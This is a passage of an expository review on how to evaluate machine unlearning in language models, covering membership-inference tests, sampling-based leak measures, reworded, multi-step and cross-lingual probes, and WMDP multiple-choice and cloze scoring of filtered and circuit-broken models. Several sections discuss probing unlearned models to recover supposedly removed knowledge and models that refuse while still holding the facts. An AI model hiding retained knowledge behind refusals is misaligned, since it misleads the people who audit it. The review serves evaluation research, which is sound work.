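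The loss on a text can also miss traces of removal. Mou, Deepak and colleagues, in *FUMA*, tried to identify which one of five questions a model had unlearned. Using the loss on the questions, they were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing, while a measure that used the model's weights was right 99% of the time.

### Why privacy researchers look at the left end of the curve

The area under the ROC curve has a weakness, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) illustrates with two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people in a dataset with certainty and guesses about the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, even though the first exposes some people completely and the second is useless.

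Carlini and colleagues found a real example in an image classifier. A test based on loss was right 60% of the time about whether an image was in the training set. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should have been the surest members, it was right only 48% of the time. When they set the threshold to flag only 0.1% of unseen images, the test found no training images. The test's overall accuracy came from images with very high loss, which was a reliable sign that an image was not in the training set. They therefore recommend reporting the hit rate at a very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%, along with the full curve.

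False alarms matter partly because most candidates are usually new. Imagine 10,100 medical records, of which 100 were in the training data. A test with a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would flag 50 training records and 1,000 new ones, so most of the flagged records would be new. With the same hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would flag 50 training records and about 10 new ones.

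An average can mislead even more after unlearning, because removed texts can look either too familiar or too unfamiliar. If half the forget set still looked more familiar than every holdout text, and the other half looked less familiar than all of them, the area would be exactly 0.5, the ideal result, even though every removed text would be identifiable. Checking both ends of the curve would reveal the problem. A leakage score near zero, like the one in *GROM*, can't rule this out by itself.

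Hayes and colleagues account for differences between items by giving each item its own test. They train many copies of a model, some that learn and then unlearn the item and others that never see it. They fit a normal distribution to the item's scores in each group, then check which distribution better explains its score in the model being tested. An ordinary test that applied one rule to all items was right less than 55% of the time on the best two unlearning methods for image classifiers, which made the methods seem to work. The item-by-item test beat guessing by two to three times as much. On PaLM 2, its accuracy stayed above 80% for invented personal details and false answers, such as that the moon is made of cheddar and cardboard. Few developers could do this for a large model, since it takes many rounds of training.

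These pairs of normal distributions, each with its own spread, resemble the unequal-variance model from psychology, except that they describe one item across many copies of a model rather than many items in one person's memory. Hayes and colleagues use them to detect removed items, not to separate recollection from familiarity. Cao and colleagues come closer to the psychologists' analysis, but the model they tested had not undergone unlearning. Inferring recollection from an unlearned model's ROC curve would be risky anyway, because an unlearning method that missed a few texts entirely would bend the left end of the curve much as recollection does.

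### Signals for familiar names

So far familiarity has meant the probability of a text, but there is also evidence of a more specific signal inside models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into simpler components, and looked for components that were active for only one of the two groups.

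Ferrando and colleagues found some components that worked for all four kinds of name. For example, one was active for the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another for the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine". The components appeared about a third of the way through the smaller model, at the last token of the name. The researchers found similar components in Meta's Llama 3.1.

These signals also affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" signal in the smaller Gemma model, it declined to answer almost every question about unfamiliar names, and also a question about a well-known player. Strengthening the "known" signal made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" signal also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the model that normally extract facts about it.

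This resembles the difference between finding the butcher's face familiar and remembering his shop, since one part of the model registers the name and others retrieve the facts. But the experiment doesn't fully separate familiarity from recall, because it defined a known name as one whose facts the model could retrieve. The researchers left out names about which the model got just one fact right. They also didn't look for the real counterparts of the butcher on the bus, which would be names that appeared often in the model's training data but about which it learned nothing.

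The result still matters for unlearning, because a method that worked mainly by strengthening the "unknown" signal would suppress facts without erasing them. Ferrando and colleagues didn't test unlearned models, so it is an open question whether any method does this.

### A predictable text can look familiar

The comparison with human memory fails most clearly when text is predictable. A model can assign a high probability to a sentence because it trained on it, or because the sentence is a cliché that any model of English would predict. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that tests with one threshold for all texts can't reliably distinguish easy texts the model never saw from difficult texts it did. Ease can mislead people too, but a participant in a memory experiment can at least try to remember whether a sentence was on the list, while a model's loss contains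 no separate record of whether it trained on the sentence.

A model might have a loss of 2.0 on a cliché it never saw and 3.5 on an odd sentence it did see. By loss alone, the cliché looks more familiar. If a reference model that saw neither has losses of 2.0 and 5.0, subtracting the first model's losses from these gives a gain of 0 for the cliché and 1.5 for the odd sentence, so the sentence the model saw now scores higher. *Gap-K%* (2026) describes a partial correction, Min-K%++, that needs no second model. It normalizes each token's log-probability before averaging, so that a token counts as surprising only relative to the alternatives at that point.

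Orhan's experiments show how much the choice of foil matters. After training on sequences of random words, the models assigned them higher probabilities than new, ordinary English sentences. Further training on news soon reduced that difference. The models could still distinguish the sequences they had trained on from other random ones, so they hadn't forgotten them. The news training had made ordinary sentences more probable. An evaluator who used only ordinary sentences as foils would have mistaken this for forgetting.

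A familiarity test also checks whether a model was trained on a particular text, while unlearning often aims to remove a fact. A model that never trained on an article about the Boardwalk may still know from another source that Oasis played its first gig there. A perfect membership test would classify the article as absent from the training data, but the model would still name the band.

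## Does failing to produce an answer show that the knowledge is gone?

Suppose a base model names Oasis as the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk, but the unlearned model doesn't. That result depends on how the evaluator phrases the question, how many replies they look at and how they score them.

### Scoring a written answer

A model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so the evaluator needs a rule for deciding whether a reply contains the fact. Unlearning researchers mostly use ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the reply and in a reference answer, ignoring any words in between. One common version divides the length of that series by the length of the reference answer:

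$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{length of the longest shared series}}{\text{number of words in the reference answer}}.$$

If the reference answer is "The band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk was Oasis", the same sentence ending in "Blur" shares 11 of the 12 words and scores 0.92. The one-word reply "Oasis" is correct but scores 0.08. An evaluator who relied on these scores would conclude that the model had leaked the answer when it said "Blur" and had successfully forgotten it when it said "Oasis".

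There are three common alternatives. Embedding similarity converts the reply and the reference answer into vectors and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. An entailment score is a classifier's estimate of whether the reply implies the reference answer. A model judge is another language model that takes the question, the reference answer and the reply, and checks whether the reply gives the essential information.

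*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU where these methods disagree. The question asks what genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in, and the correct answer is historical fiction. A model replied that she "predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy". This reply scored 0.8 on ROUGE-L and 0.83 on embedding similarity, but the entailment classifier and the judge both gave it 0.

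Conversely, ROUGE-L can give correct answers low scores. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) gives examples from TOFU in which this happened because the model had worded the answers differently. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) compared ROUGE-L with people's judgments of the answers to 360 questions. The ROC curve for ROUGE-L showed that it separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, while a language model used as a judge agreed with people almost perfectly. Replacing ROUGE-L with the judge also changed the ranking of unlearning methods on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people.

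Word overlap works better when the reference answer is just a keyword, such as a number. Embedding similarity is harder to interpret, because a wrong answer of the right type can score well. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* that a reference model never trained on the removed facts scored 0.57 on average. A similar score from an unlearned model is therefore not evidence that it retains those facts.

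### One reply or many

Most unlearning tests use *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable next token, so a question gets the same reply every time. Chatbots usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, which means that users sometimes see answers that greedy decoding never produces. If the right answer appears with probability $p$ in each independent sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ samples is

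$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If a model has probability $p = 0.05$ of producing the answer in each independent sample, the chance that the answer appears at least once is 5% with one sample, 64% with 20 and 99.4% with 100. A test that uses greedy decoding would probably miss it.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, showed that this happens in practice. They tested the same Harry Potter version of Llama 2 as Shi and colleagues, and counted a leak whenever a reply contained the keyword of the right answer. With greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten everything. When they sampled replies instead, the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

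An upper bound allows for leaks that the samples missed, so it can be high even if no sample leaked. For example, 20 samples without a leak give a 95% upper bound of 14%. But this can't explain the 38% if Scholten and colleagues drew equally many samples for each question. Questions with no leaks would then all get the lowest possible bound, which must be 10% or less because most questions had bounds in that range. Any question with a bound above 10% must therefore have leaked at least once, though some of those leaks may have been lucky guesses.

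Reisizadeh and colleagues extended this approach with a measure they call leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing reply among $k$ samples:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big],$$

where $S_j$ is the score of reply $j$. If the score is 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, this equals $1 - (1-p)^k$ for a single question. They estimated it from 200 replies per question. The results below are for a model with about a billion parameters that had to forget 20 of TOFU's invented authors, and they use the entailment score.

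| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| Negative preference optimization | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| Reference model | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but a model can also produce correct answers by guessing. The reference model never trained on the authors in the questions, so it must have been guessing when it answered 62.2% of them correctly at least once in 128 samples. Guessing is often easy because, as Singh and colleagues point out, many TOFU questions have yes-or-no answers. The gap between an unlearned model and the reference model is better evidence that knowledge remains. For negative preference optimization, that gap is 4 points with one sample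 and 12 with 128.

RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly finds answers that the model still leaks and trains against them. The trained model scores far below one that never knew the facts, though the researchers treat this low score as the best result. Like abnormally low familiarity with a text, such a low score suggests that training taught the model to avoid the right answers.

The averages also hide large differences between questions. Negative preference optimization leaked on 74.5% of questions within 128 samples, but it would have leaked on practically all of them if every question had leaked in 20.6% of samples. The model must therefore almost never have given the right answer to roughly a quarter of the questions. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling barely changed the average (from 19.0% to 20.5%) because two opposite changes cancelled out. Questions that had not leaked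 under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples, while those that had leaked did so in only 62.4%.

Two of the published examples show why a reference model matters here too. One question asks for the name of an invented author born in Tel Aviv, and the answer is Moshe Ben-David. With little randomness, both the unlearned model and the reference model answered "Amos Golan". When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled from a wider range of tokens, the right name appeared among the unlearned model's 128 replies but not among the reference model's. The other question asks which bus route replaced route 666 to Hel in Poland. Both models produced the answer, 669, at least once in 64 samples, so the unlearned model's correct answer alone is poor evidence of remaining knowledge.

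Sampling may help partly because an early token can act as a cue for the rest of the answer, as the first letter did in Xia and colleagues' experiments. One question asked for the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, which was £45.50. In the samples that leaked the price, the first digit had a probability of 18%, and a digit near the end had a probability of 86%. But only two of 500 samples leaked it, and prices often end in a zero or a five.

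### The same question in other words

A model might also stop answering the exact question used in unlearning but still answer a reworded one. Singh and colleagues tested this with 100 questions about lesser-known history, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They wrote 15 rewordings of each question and asked them both alone and after three questions and answers about facts the model was meant to keep. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every version. Compared with asking once, this method raised measured accuracy on the removed facts by up to 43% after unlearning. It also raised the original model's accuracy by 31%, so much of the increase may come from giving a model more chances.

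Shao and colleagues found that rewording the questions had little effect. They taught a model facts about recent events, using one question per fact, and then applied six unlearning methods using the same questions. They used three rewordings of each question only for testing. On average, ROUGE-L scores for the removed facts were between 3.7 points lower and 1.6 points higher on the rewordings than on the original questions.

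The two results are compatible, because Singh and colleagues counted a fact as recalled if any attempt succeeded, whereas Shao and colleagues averaged across attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering each of 15 rewordings of a question correctly, independently of the others. Its average accuracy is 5%, but it will answer at least one rewording correctly for 54% of the facts. A company worried about what a typical user sees might prefer the average, while someone who wants a private fact to be unobtainable needs to know whether any rewording produces it.

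Shao and colleagues' result may also depend on how the model learned the facts. Rewording the questions lowered the model's scores on facts it was supposed to keep by as much as 20.7 points, so its knowledge seems to have been tied to the original wording. Reworded questions would then be poor cues for the removed facts too, much as "table" was a poor cue for CHAIR for people who had studied CHAIR next to "glue". A model that has read about a fact in many texts might respond better to new wordings.

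*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) provides 52,916 versions of 4,000 TOFU questions, which could be used for a finer comparison. It sorts the versions into 25 types, such as changes of tense, and includes an unchanged version as a control.

### Questions that take several steps

A question can also reach a fact indirectly. You can ask who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance instead of asking who wrote *The Shining*. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) first prompted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for facts about various people. They turned its answers into a network of linked facts and used the links to write questions that take one, two or three steps to answer. They then tested 12 methods for removing knowledge of those people from the model.

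| Steps in the question | Accuracy before unlearning | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One | 98.6% | 20.1% |
| Two | 97.2% | 27.0% |
| Three | 84.1% | 33.9% |

The original model was less accurate on questions with more steps, while the unlearned models were more accurate on them. The unlearned models kept 20% of the original model's accuracy on one-step questions and 40% on three-step questions. Using other names for the people and things in two-step questions raised accuracy by another 2.4 points.

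Shah and colleagues suggest that direct and indirect questions use different parts of the model. When they decoded its activations, the answer to a direct question mostly appeared in the middle layers. For a two-step question, the book appeared in the early layers and the author in later ones. Unlearning might therefore disrupt the direct route and leave the indirect one intact. They offer this only as a possible explanation. A simpler explanation for at least part of the effect is that a longer question contains more clues to guess from. A reference model would help separate the two explanations but, as with WMDP, would be expensive to make.

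### Other languages and scripts

Shao and colleagues also unlearned facts in one language and asked about them in nine others. The base model's average ROUGE-L score was 0.77. After unlearning, the six methods averaged between 0.02 and 0.15 in the language used for unlearning, and between 0.04 and 0.16 in the others. Shao and colleagues describe the forgetting as incomplete because scores were higher in the other languages. But the reference model, which had never learned the facts, scored 0.21, so on average the unlearned models did worse than it in every language.

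The average hides some clear failures. After unlearning in Bengali with gradient difference, the model still scored 0.52 on the removed facts in English, whereas after unlearning in English it scored only 0.01 in Bengali. Low scores in other languages can also be a sign of damage. With negative preference optimization, the model scored 0.74 on the facts it was supposed to keep when asked in the language used for unlearning, but only 0.39 in the others.

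Even the script used in a test can change the result. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, made a model unlearn TOFU's fictional authors in English and then tested it in several languages. It passed in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. Their main analysis covers a single unlearning method. They used TOFU's statistical comparison with a reference model instead of scoring written replies, so the failure shows that traces of the authors remained, but not that the model would have named them if asked in Hindi.

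### Ignorance, refusal, invention and broken text

An unlearned model can fail because it doesn't know the answer, refuses to give it, makes one up or produces broken text. Most scoring methods give all four failures the same mark, and the wording of the reply doesn't always show which one occurred. "I don't know" could come from a model that has lost the fact or from one trained to say so. A model that never learned the fact often gives a confident wrong answer, as the reference model did with "Amos Golan", even though such an answer may look like concealment.

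In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) examined these outcomes for nine unlearning methods, using biology questions from WMDP. They call a model honest about removed knowledge if it admits it doesn't know and says so again when asked a second time. None of the nine methods met their standards. Gradient-ascent methods tended to produce repeated or meaningless tokens. RMU, which scrambles the model's activations, often led to invented answers, and the model declined to answer only 1.4% of the questions.

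After RMU, extra training to say "I don't know" raised that figure to 63.4%, but the model still refused only 26.2% of the questions after one simple follow-up. A new method, ReVa, steers the model's activations on the removed topic towards the pattern they have when it refuses. With ReVa after RMU, the model refused 60.9% of the questions at first and 45.4% after the follow-up. A more stable refusal may be better for users, but it isn't better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, since ReVa trains it to refuse. A model that gives up a refusal doesn't necessarily know the answer either, because its next reply may be invented.

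Gu and colleagues found clearer evidence of concealment in a method that trains the model directly to say "I don't know". The model often refused written questions but still did well when it could choose from options. The researchers also added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions, and models unlearned with gradient-ascent methods chose it very often. But these models chose the fifth option about as often when its text was "I like the weather in California". Shuffling the options reduced the rate to around the 20% expected from guessing, so the models had favoured the last position.

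Singh and colleagues' method, JensUn, did best on their strict rewording test, but it also trains a refusal. It teaches the model to answer "No idea" to five wordings of each question that don't appear in the test. Afterwards, the model answered none of the 100 questions correctly in any version. This shows that forgetting can carry over to new wordings, but we can't tell from the replies alone whether the model lost the facts or learned a refusal that carries over equally well.

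Gibberish is the least informative outcome, because a model that can't write a coherent sentence can't state the answer even if it still has the knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues found no leaks in the written answers of a model unlearned with negative preference optimization on WMDP, but the model was producing gibberish. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) uses a judge to score each reply separately for fluency and for how far its meaning is from the removed answer. A developer can then tell whether the model wrote a coherent reply without the answer or stopped making sense.

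A failed free-response test is evidence about the model's behaviour, and repeated sampling can make that evidence fairly precise. If the right answer doesn't appear in 200 independent samples, its probability per sample is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to the wording, language and sampling settings used in the test. The case for real forgetting is stronger if the base model knew the answer and the unlearned model writes normally and makes about the same guesses as a reference model across many kinds of question. Even then, the model may store the fact in a form that its written answers don't reveal.

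## Does a right answer on a multiple-choice or cloze test show that the knowledge remains?

A model that picks Oasis out of four options as the band from the Boardwalk may never have stored the fact, though a model that can't name the band may still store it. Researchers who use the WMDP benchmark usually judge unlearning by how far the multiple-choice score falls. If the score stops falling at 35%, either some of the knowledge remains or a model that never had the knowledge would also score 35%.

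### The chance floor

A model that guesses evenly among four options is right 25% of the time on average, which is called the *chance floor*. A guesser's score on any one test varies around this average, usually falling between 17% and 34% on 100 questions and between 22% and 28% on 1,000. A score of 30% on a short test is therefore no evidence of knowledge.

The classical correction for guessing converts a score into an estimate of how many answers the model knew. Suppose it knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest. Its score is then

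$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{p - 1/4}{3/4}.$$

A score of 40% gives $k = 0.2$, so the model would know a fifth of the answers. Deducting a third of a mark for each wrong answer, as in an exam, gives the same score.

The formula assumes that knowledge is all-or-none, meaning that the model either has the answer or has no information about it. (Signal detection theory, which treats forced choice as a comparison of graded strengths, doesn't need this assumption.) But a model might have the information that the Boardwalk was in Manchester, that Blur came from London and that Pulp came from Sheffield. It could then rule out Blur and Pulp and guess between Oasis and The Stone Roses. If it could rule out two of the four options on every question, it would score 50%, and the formula would credit it with a third of the answers even though it had none of them.

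This is a serious problem for unlearning, since a developer who removes one fact about Oasis usually wants the model to keep its knowledge of Manchester. The formula can also err in the other direction, because a model that has learned a common misconception may choose a particular wrong option often enough to score below 25% and get a negative $k$. The corrected figure is still useful for comparing scores, but it is not a count of stored facts.

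### Answering without the question

A model can answer some multiple-choice questions from the wording of the options alone. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) gives an example from a multiple-choice version of TOFU, a question about how the invented author Carmen Montenegro uses her Chilean background in her novels. Each of the five wrong options contains a word such as "mistakenly", "erroneously" or "incorrect", while the right one mentions Chile's cultural heritage without calling it a mistake. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored above about 63% on the test without any training on the invented authors, and Easley and Farquhar removed the questions it could guess before using the rest.

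WMDP has the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest option gives the right answer to 46% of the biology questions. When they showed three language models the options without the questions, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 32B 50.1%.

Llama 3.3 had the highest score of the three, and the reported cutoff for its training data is December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. This is evidence against the possibility that the models had seen the benchmark during training and memorized the answers.

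All three models answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. O'Brien and colleagues treat these as *shortcut questions*, meaning that a model can answer them from the options alone, and call the other 868 the robust set. The three models must have used many of the same cues, because they would all have been right on only about 180 questions if they had succeeded independently.

### Scores of models that never learned the material

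O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which never learned most of the material, help show how much these shortcuts matter. The researchers changed only which documents the models trained on, so any difference in scores should come from the filtering or from random variation between training runs.

The strong filter used only the keyword list, while the weak filter also used the classifier to keep some flagged documents in a shorter final phase of training. The models' accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was as follows.

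| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The first column shows why 25%, the score expected by chance, is the wrong target for unlearning on this benchmark. A model trained on almost none of the relevant text still scores about 40%. If the unfiltered model also scored 40% after unlearning, it would do no better than a model that never had the knowledge, even though it would be 15 points above chance.

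On the remaining questions, the correction for guessing turns the unfiltered model's 43.2% into 24% and the filtered model's 34.7% into 13%. Taken literally, filtering removed a little under half of the model's knowledge. But the filtered model's 13% may not be knowledge of the filtered material, because removing the shortcut questions didn't lower the floor, the score possible without that knowledge, to 25%. O'Brien and colleagues removed a question only if all three models answered it correctly from the options alone. The published figures imply that, under the same condition, the three models would have answered 34%, 29% and 27% of the remaining questions correctly. If the true floor is 29%, the filtered model's 13% shrinks to about 8%. If it is 34%, the 13% shrinks to almost nothing. However, the three models are much larger than the filtered one and their training data had no such filter,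 so they may be better at picking the right answer from the options alone.

Filtering out biology text lowered accuracy by 24 points on the shortcut questions and by 9 points on the rest. This suggests that answering the shortcut questions takes more than skill at tests, which filtering should hardly have affected. After correction for guessing, filtering cut the score by roughly half in both groups, from 64% to 32% on the shortcut questions and from 24% to 13% on the others.

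A question that a model can answer from the options alone may still require knowledge. Someone who knows the subject can often tell which of four statements is true, or work out from the options what the question must have been. Dropping these questions makes the test harder to game but also discards some evidence about what the model knows.

O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered model did worse because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions in training. They gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra training on nearly 99,000 such questions, after removing any that matched the keyword list. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust set, and the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore can't explain the gap.

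### Cloze scoring in practice

Scoring each option separately is another way to deal with shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues used cloze scoring, dividing each option's log-probability by its length. The model never sees the options together, so it can't choose one for being the longest.

The correction for length matters on a benchmark where the right option is often the longest, but it can also change the answer unhelpfully. Here are made-up probabilities for two answers to the Boardwalk question, with length counted in tokens.

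| Candidate | Probability of each token | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis | 0.05 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| The Stone Roses | 0.02, 0.5, 0.9 | −4.7 | −1.6 |

The model assigns Oasis a higher total probability than The Stone Roses, but the average per token is higher for The Stone Roses because the last two tokens of that name are easy to predict after the first. A model can therefore fail a cloze question scored by averages even though it assigns the right answer a higher total probability.

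Some questions make no sense without visible options, for example if one option is "all of the above" or if the question asks which of the following is the most important. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find these and excluded 197, leaving 1,076.

The cloze set and the robust set are therefore different selections from the same benchmark. Only 197 questions were left out of the cloze set, so it must still contain at least 208 of the 405 shortcut questions. That complicates any comparison between the two formats. However, you'd expect easy questions to raise cloze scores, and the scores were lower.

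### Two formats, two rankings

The comparison includes *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that developers apply after training. It trains a model so that hazardous text produces activations unrelated to the ones it used to produce, while the activations for ordinary text stay the same. This resembles RMU. A stronger version adds *latent adversarial training*, in which the developer repeatedly disturbs the model's activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to resist.

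The research group EleutherAI published the results for both formats with the models. These figures come from its *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, and the multiple-choice figures differ slightly from those above, presumably because the runs were separate.

| Model | Multiple choice, robust set | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% |
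| Circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% |
| Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Strong filter and circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% |

Both filtered models score within the range expected from guessing on the cloze test, but well above it on multiple choice. The ranking of methods also depends on the format, since circuit breaking seems to remove more than the strong filter on multiple choice (29.5% against 35.4%) but less on the cloze test (29.1% against 24.4%).

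Each of these gaps is about two and a half standard errors, so they're probably real. But the reversal disappears with the stronger version of circuit breaking, which ties with the strong filter on the cloze test and still beats it on multiple choice.

### Why do filtered models still do well on multiple choice?

The filtered models may simply be good at multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues lean towards this explanation for a related result. They looked for a single change to a model's activations that would make it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied that change during the real test. It raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly well but didn't work on the cloze test. A change that revealed stored facts should have helped with both formats, so they suspect it taught the models general tricks for picking options.

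A failed experiment also suggests that models can score higher without knowing more. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to contain false information, then trained filtered models on the rewritten papers, hoping to make the models even more ignorant. The models' scores often went up. False papers shouldn't teach true facts, and the researchers speculate that text resembling biology made the models better at exploiting cues in the answer options. But for one version, the researchers instructed Claude to leave common knowledge unchanged, so those papers could also have taught the models some real biology.

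The best evidence for shortcuts may be a new test that O'Brien and colleagues built from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. They asked Claude to write a multiple-choice question about each abstract and try not to make the right option the longest. In their plain-language account of the project, they report that the filtered model scored close to chance when it couldn't see the abstracts. The test used the same format as WMDP, so multiple choice alone doesn't raise a filtered model's score above 25%. However, they also asked Claude for questions that would challenge experts, and partial knowledge helps less on harder questions.

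The second explanation is partial knowledge. The filtered models still learned plenty of ordinary biology, and on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the strongly filtered model scored 43.2%, compared with 44.9% for the unfiltered one. General knowledge could let a model rule out an implausible option. If the strongly filtered model ruled out one wrong option on every question about the removed knowledge and guessed among the other three, it would score 33%, which is close to its actual score on those questions.

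The filter may also have missed some of the target material, though probably not much. In the researchers' tests, the keyword list caught 98% of the documents it should have caught. Most of those documents were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, so the list may have missed a larger share of the target material on ordinary web pages.

Partial knowledge and shortcuts are hard to tell apart, because both let a model pick an answer it couldn't have produced. The difference may not matter much for judging whether removal worked, since neither means that the model has the removed fact. It might still matter to a developer worried about misuse, because a model with enough general biology knowledge to rule out wrong answers could be more useful to someone than one that only picks the longest option.

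The third explanation is that the filtered models contain some knowledge that multiple choice detects but the less sensitive cloze test misses. Cloze scores are also lower than multiple-choice scores for models from which nobody has tried to keep out or remove knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested several such models, including these.

| Model | All questions | Robust set | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
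| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Unfiltered model | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |

Gemma 3 4B scores 9 points higher than the unfiltered model on the robust set, but the two are level on the cloze test. If Gemma contains more of the knowledge, the cloze test did not detect the difference.

The cloze test's lower sensitivity probably doesn't fully explain the strongly filtered model's low score on it. After correction for guessing, the unfiltered model scores 24% on the robust multiple-choice set and 15% on the cloze test, or about three fifths as much. At the same ratio, the strongly filtered model's 13% on multiple choice would become about 8% on the cloze test, for a raw score of 31%. It actually scored 24.4%, which is too far below 31% to be bad luck. This is only a rough check, because it assumes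 that weak knowledge shrinks in the same proportion as strong knowledge and compares two different sets of questions. But it suggests that the filtered model's above-chance performance on multiple choice comes mostly from something other than ordinary stored facts.

### What circuit breaking takes away

The last row of the format comparison helps explain the reversed ranking. When O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the strongly filtered model, its multiple-choice score fell from 35.4% to 25.0%. That model already had hardly any hazardous knowledge, so circuit breaking must have removed something else, such as the ability to use the options or to apply general biology to them.

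Some of the loss may be general damage, because the model's MMLU score also fell by almost 4 points. But the version with latent adversarial training lowered the filtered model's multiple-choice score to 27.8% while reducing its MMLU score by only about 1 point.

Circuit breaking lowered the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score by 13.5 points. It can lower the score by about 10 points even in a model with little to remove, so much of that drop may not come from removing knowledge. The test with abstracts supports this. The filtered models could answer its questions when the abstract was in the prompt, but models with circuit breaking still did badly. They seem to have lost the ability to handle the topic at all, whether or not the facts were still in their weights.

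Multiple choice therefore makes circuit breaking look more effective than it is, because a model that can't process a question about biology can't exploit the answer options either. The cloze score of 29.1% is more informative here. It is about three standard errors above chance, which suggests that some knowledge survived. But a model that scores at chance on the cloze test may still have the knowledge. The stronger version of circuit breaking gets exactly the same cloze score as the strong filter, even though only the circuit-broken model was trained on the hazardous text.

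A right answer on either format is weak evidence by itself that the knowledge remains. A cloze score well above chance is better evidence than a multiple-choice one because the model can't get it by comparing the options. It can still come from guessable answers, including options that read more like correct science. On multiple choice, the evidence is how far the model scores above a reference model. For WMDP's biology questions, that means above roughly 35% on the robust set for a model of this size and training. Larger models may be better at using the options, so the figure won't carry over to them.

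### Questions that the removed text never covered

An unlearning method hasn't necessarily failed if real knowledge remains in the model. Unlearning usually starts from a forget set of documents, and the benchmark may test knowledge that isn't in them. WMDP comes with documents for this purpose. The match should be good for biology, because the collection includes papers that the question writers used, but it looks much worse for cybersecurity.

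In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap by searching the documents for words from each correct answer that had at least seven characters and were not very common. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

Hu and colleagues then read five of the cybersecurity matches and judged that four were coincidences. In one, the answer contained "special" and the document contained "specially" in an unrelated passage. Another question asked for the output of a short computer program, which a model has to work out rather than remember. Only one document would help with its question, and it gave a similar example rather than the answer. From this, they estimate that the documents teach the answers to about 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions.

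That estimate is very uncertain. One genuine match out of five is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 70%, so the documents might cover almost none of the questions or as many as a third. The five were the first matches on the list, not a random sample. The search also could not match answers made up of short words or numbers, even if a document stated them outright, so 46% may not be the upper limit that Hu and colleagues take it to be.

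The broader point is still plausible. Easley and Farquhar separately found that many of the cybersecurity documents looked like copies of web pages from the code-sharing site GitHub, with at most a few useful sentences among the menus and buttons. They had to clean the collection before using it.

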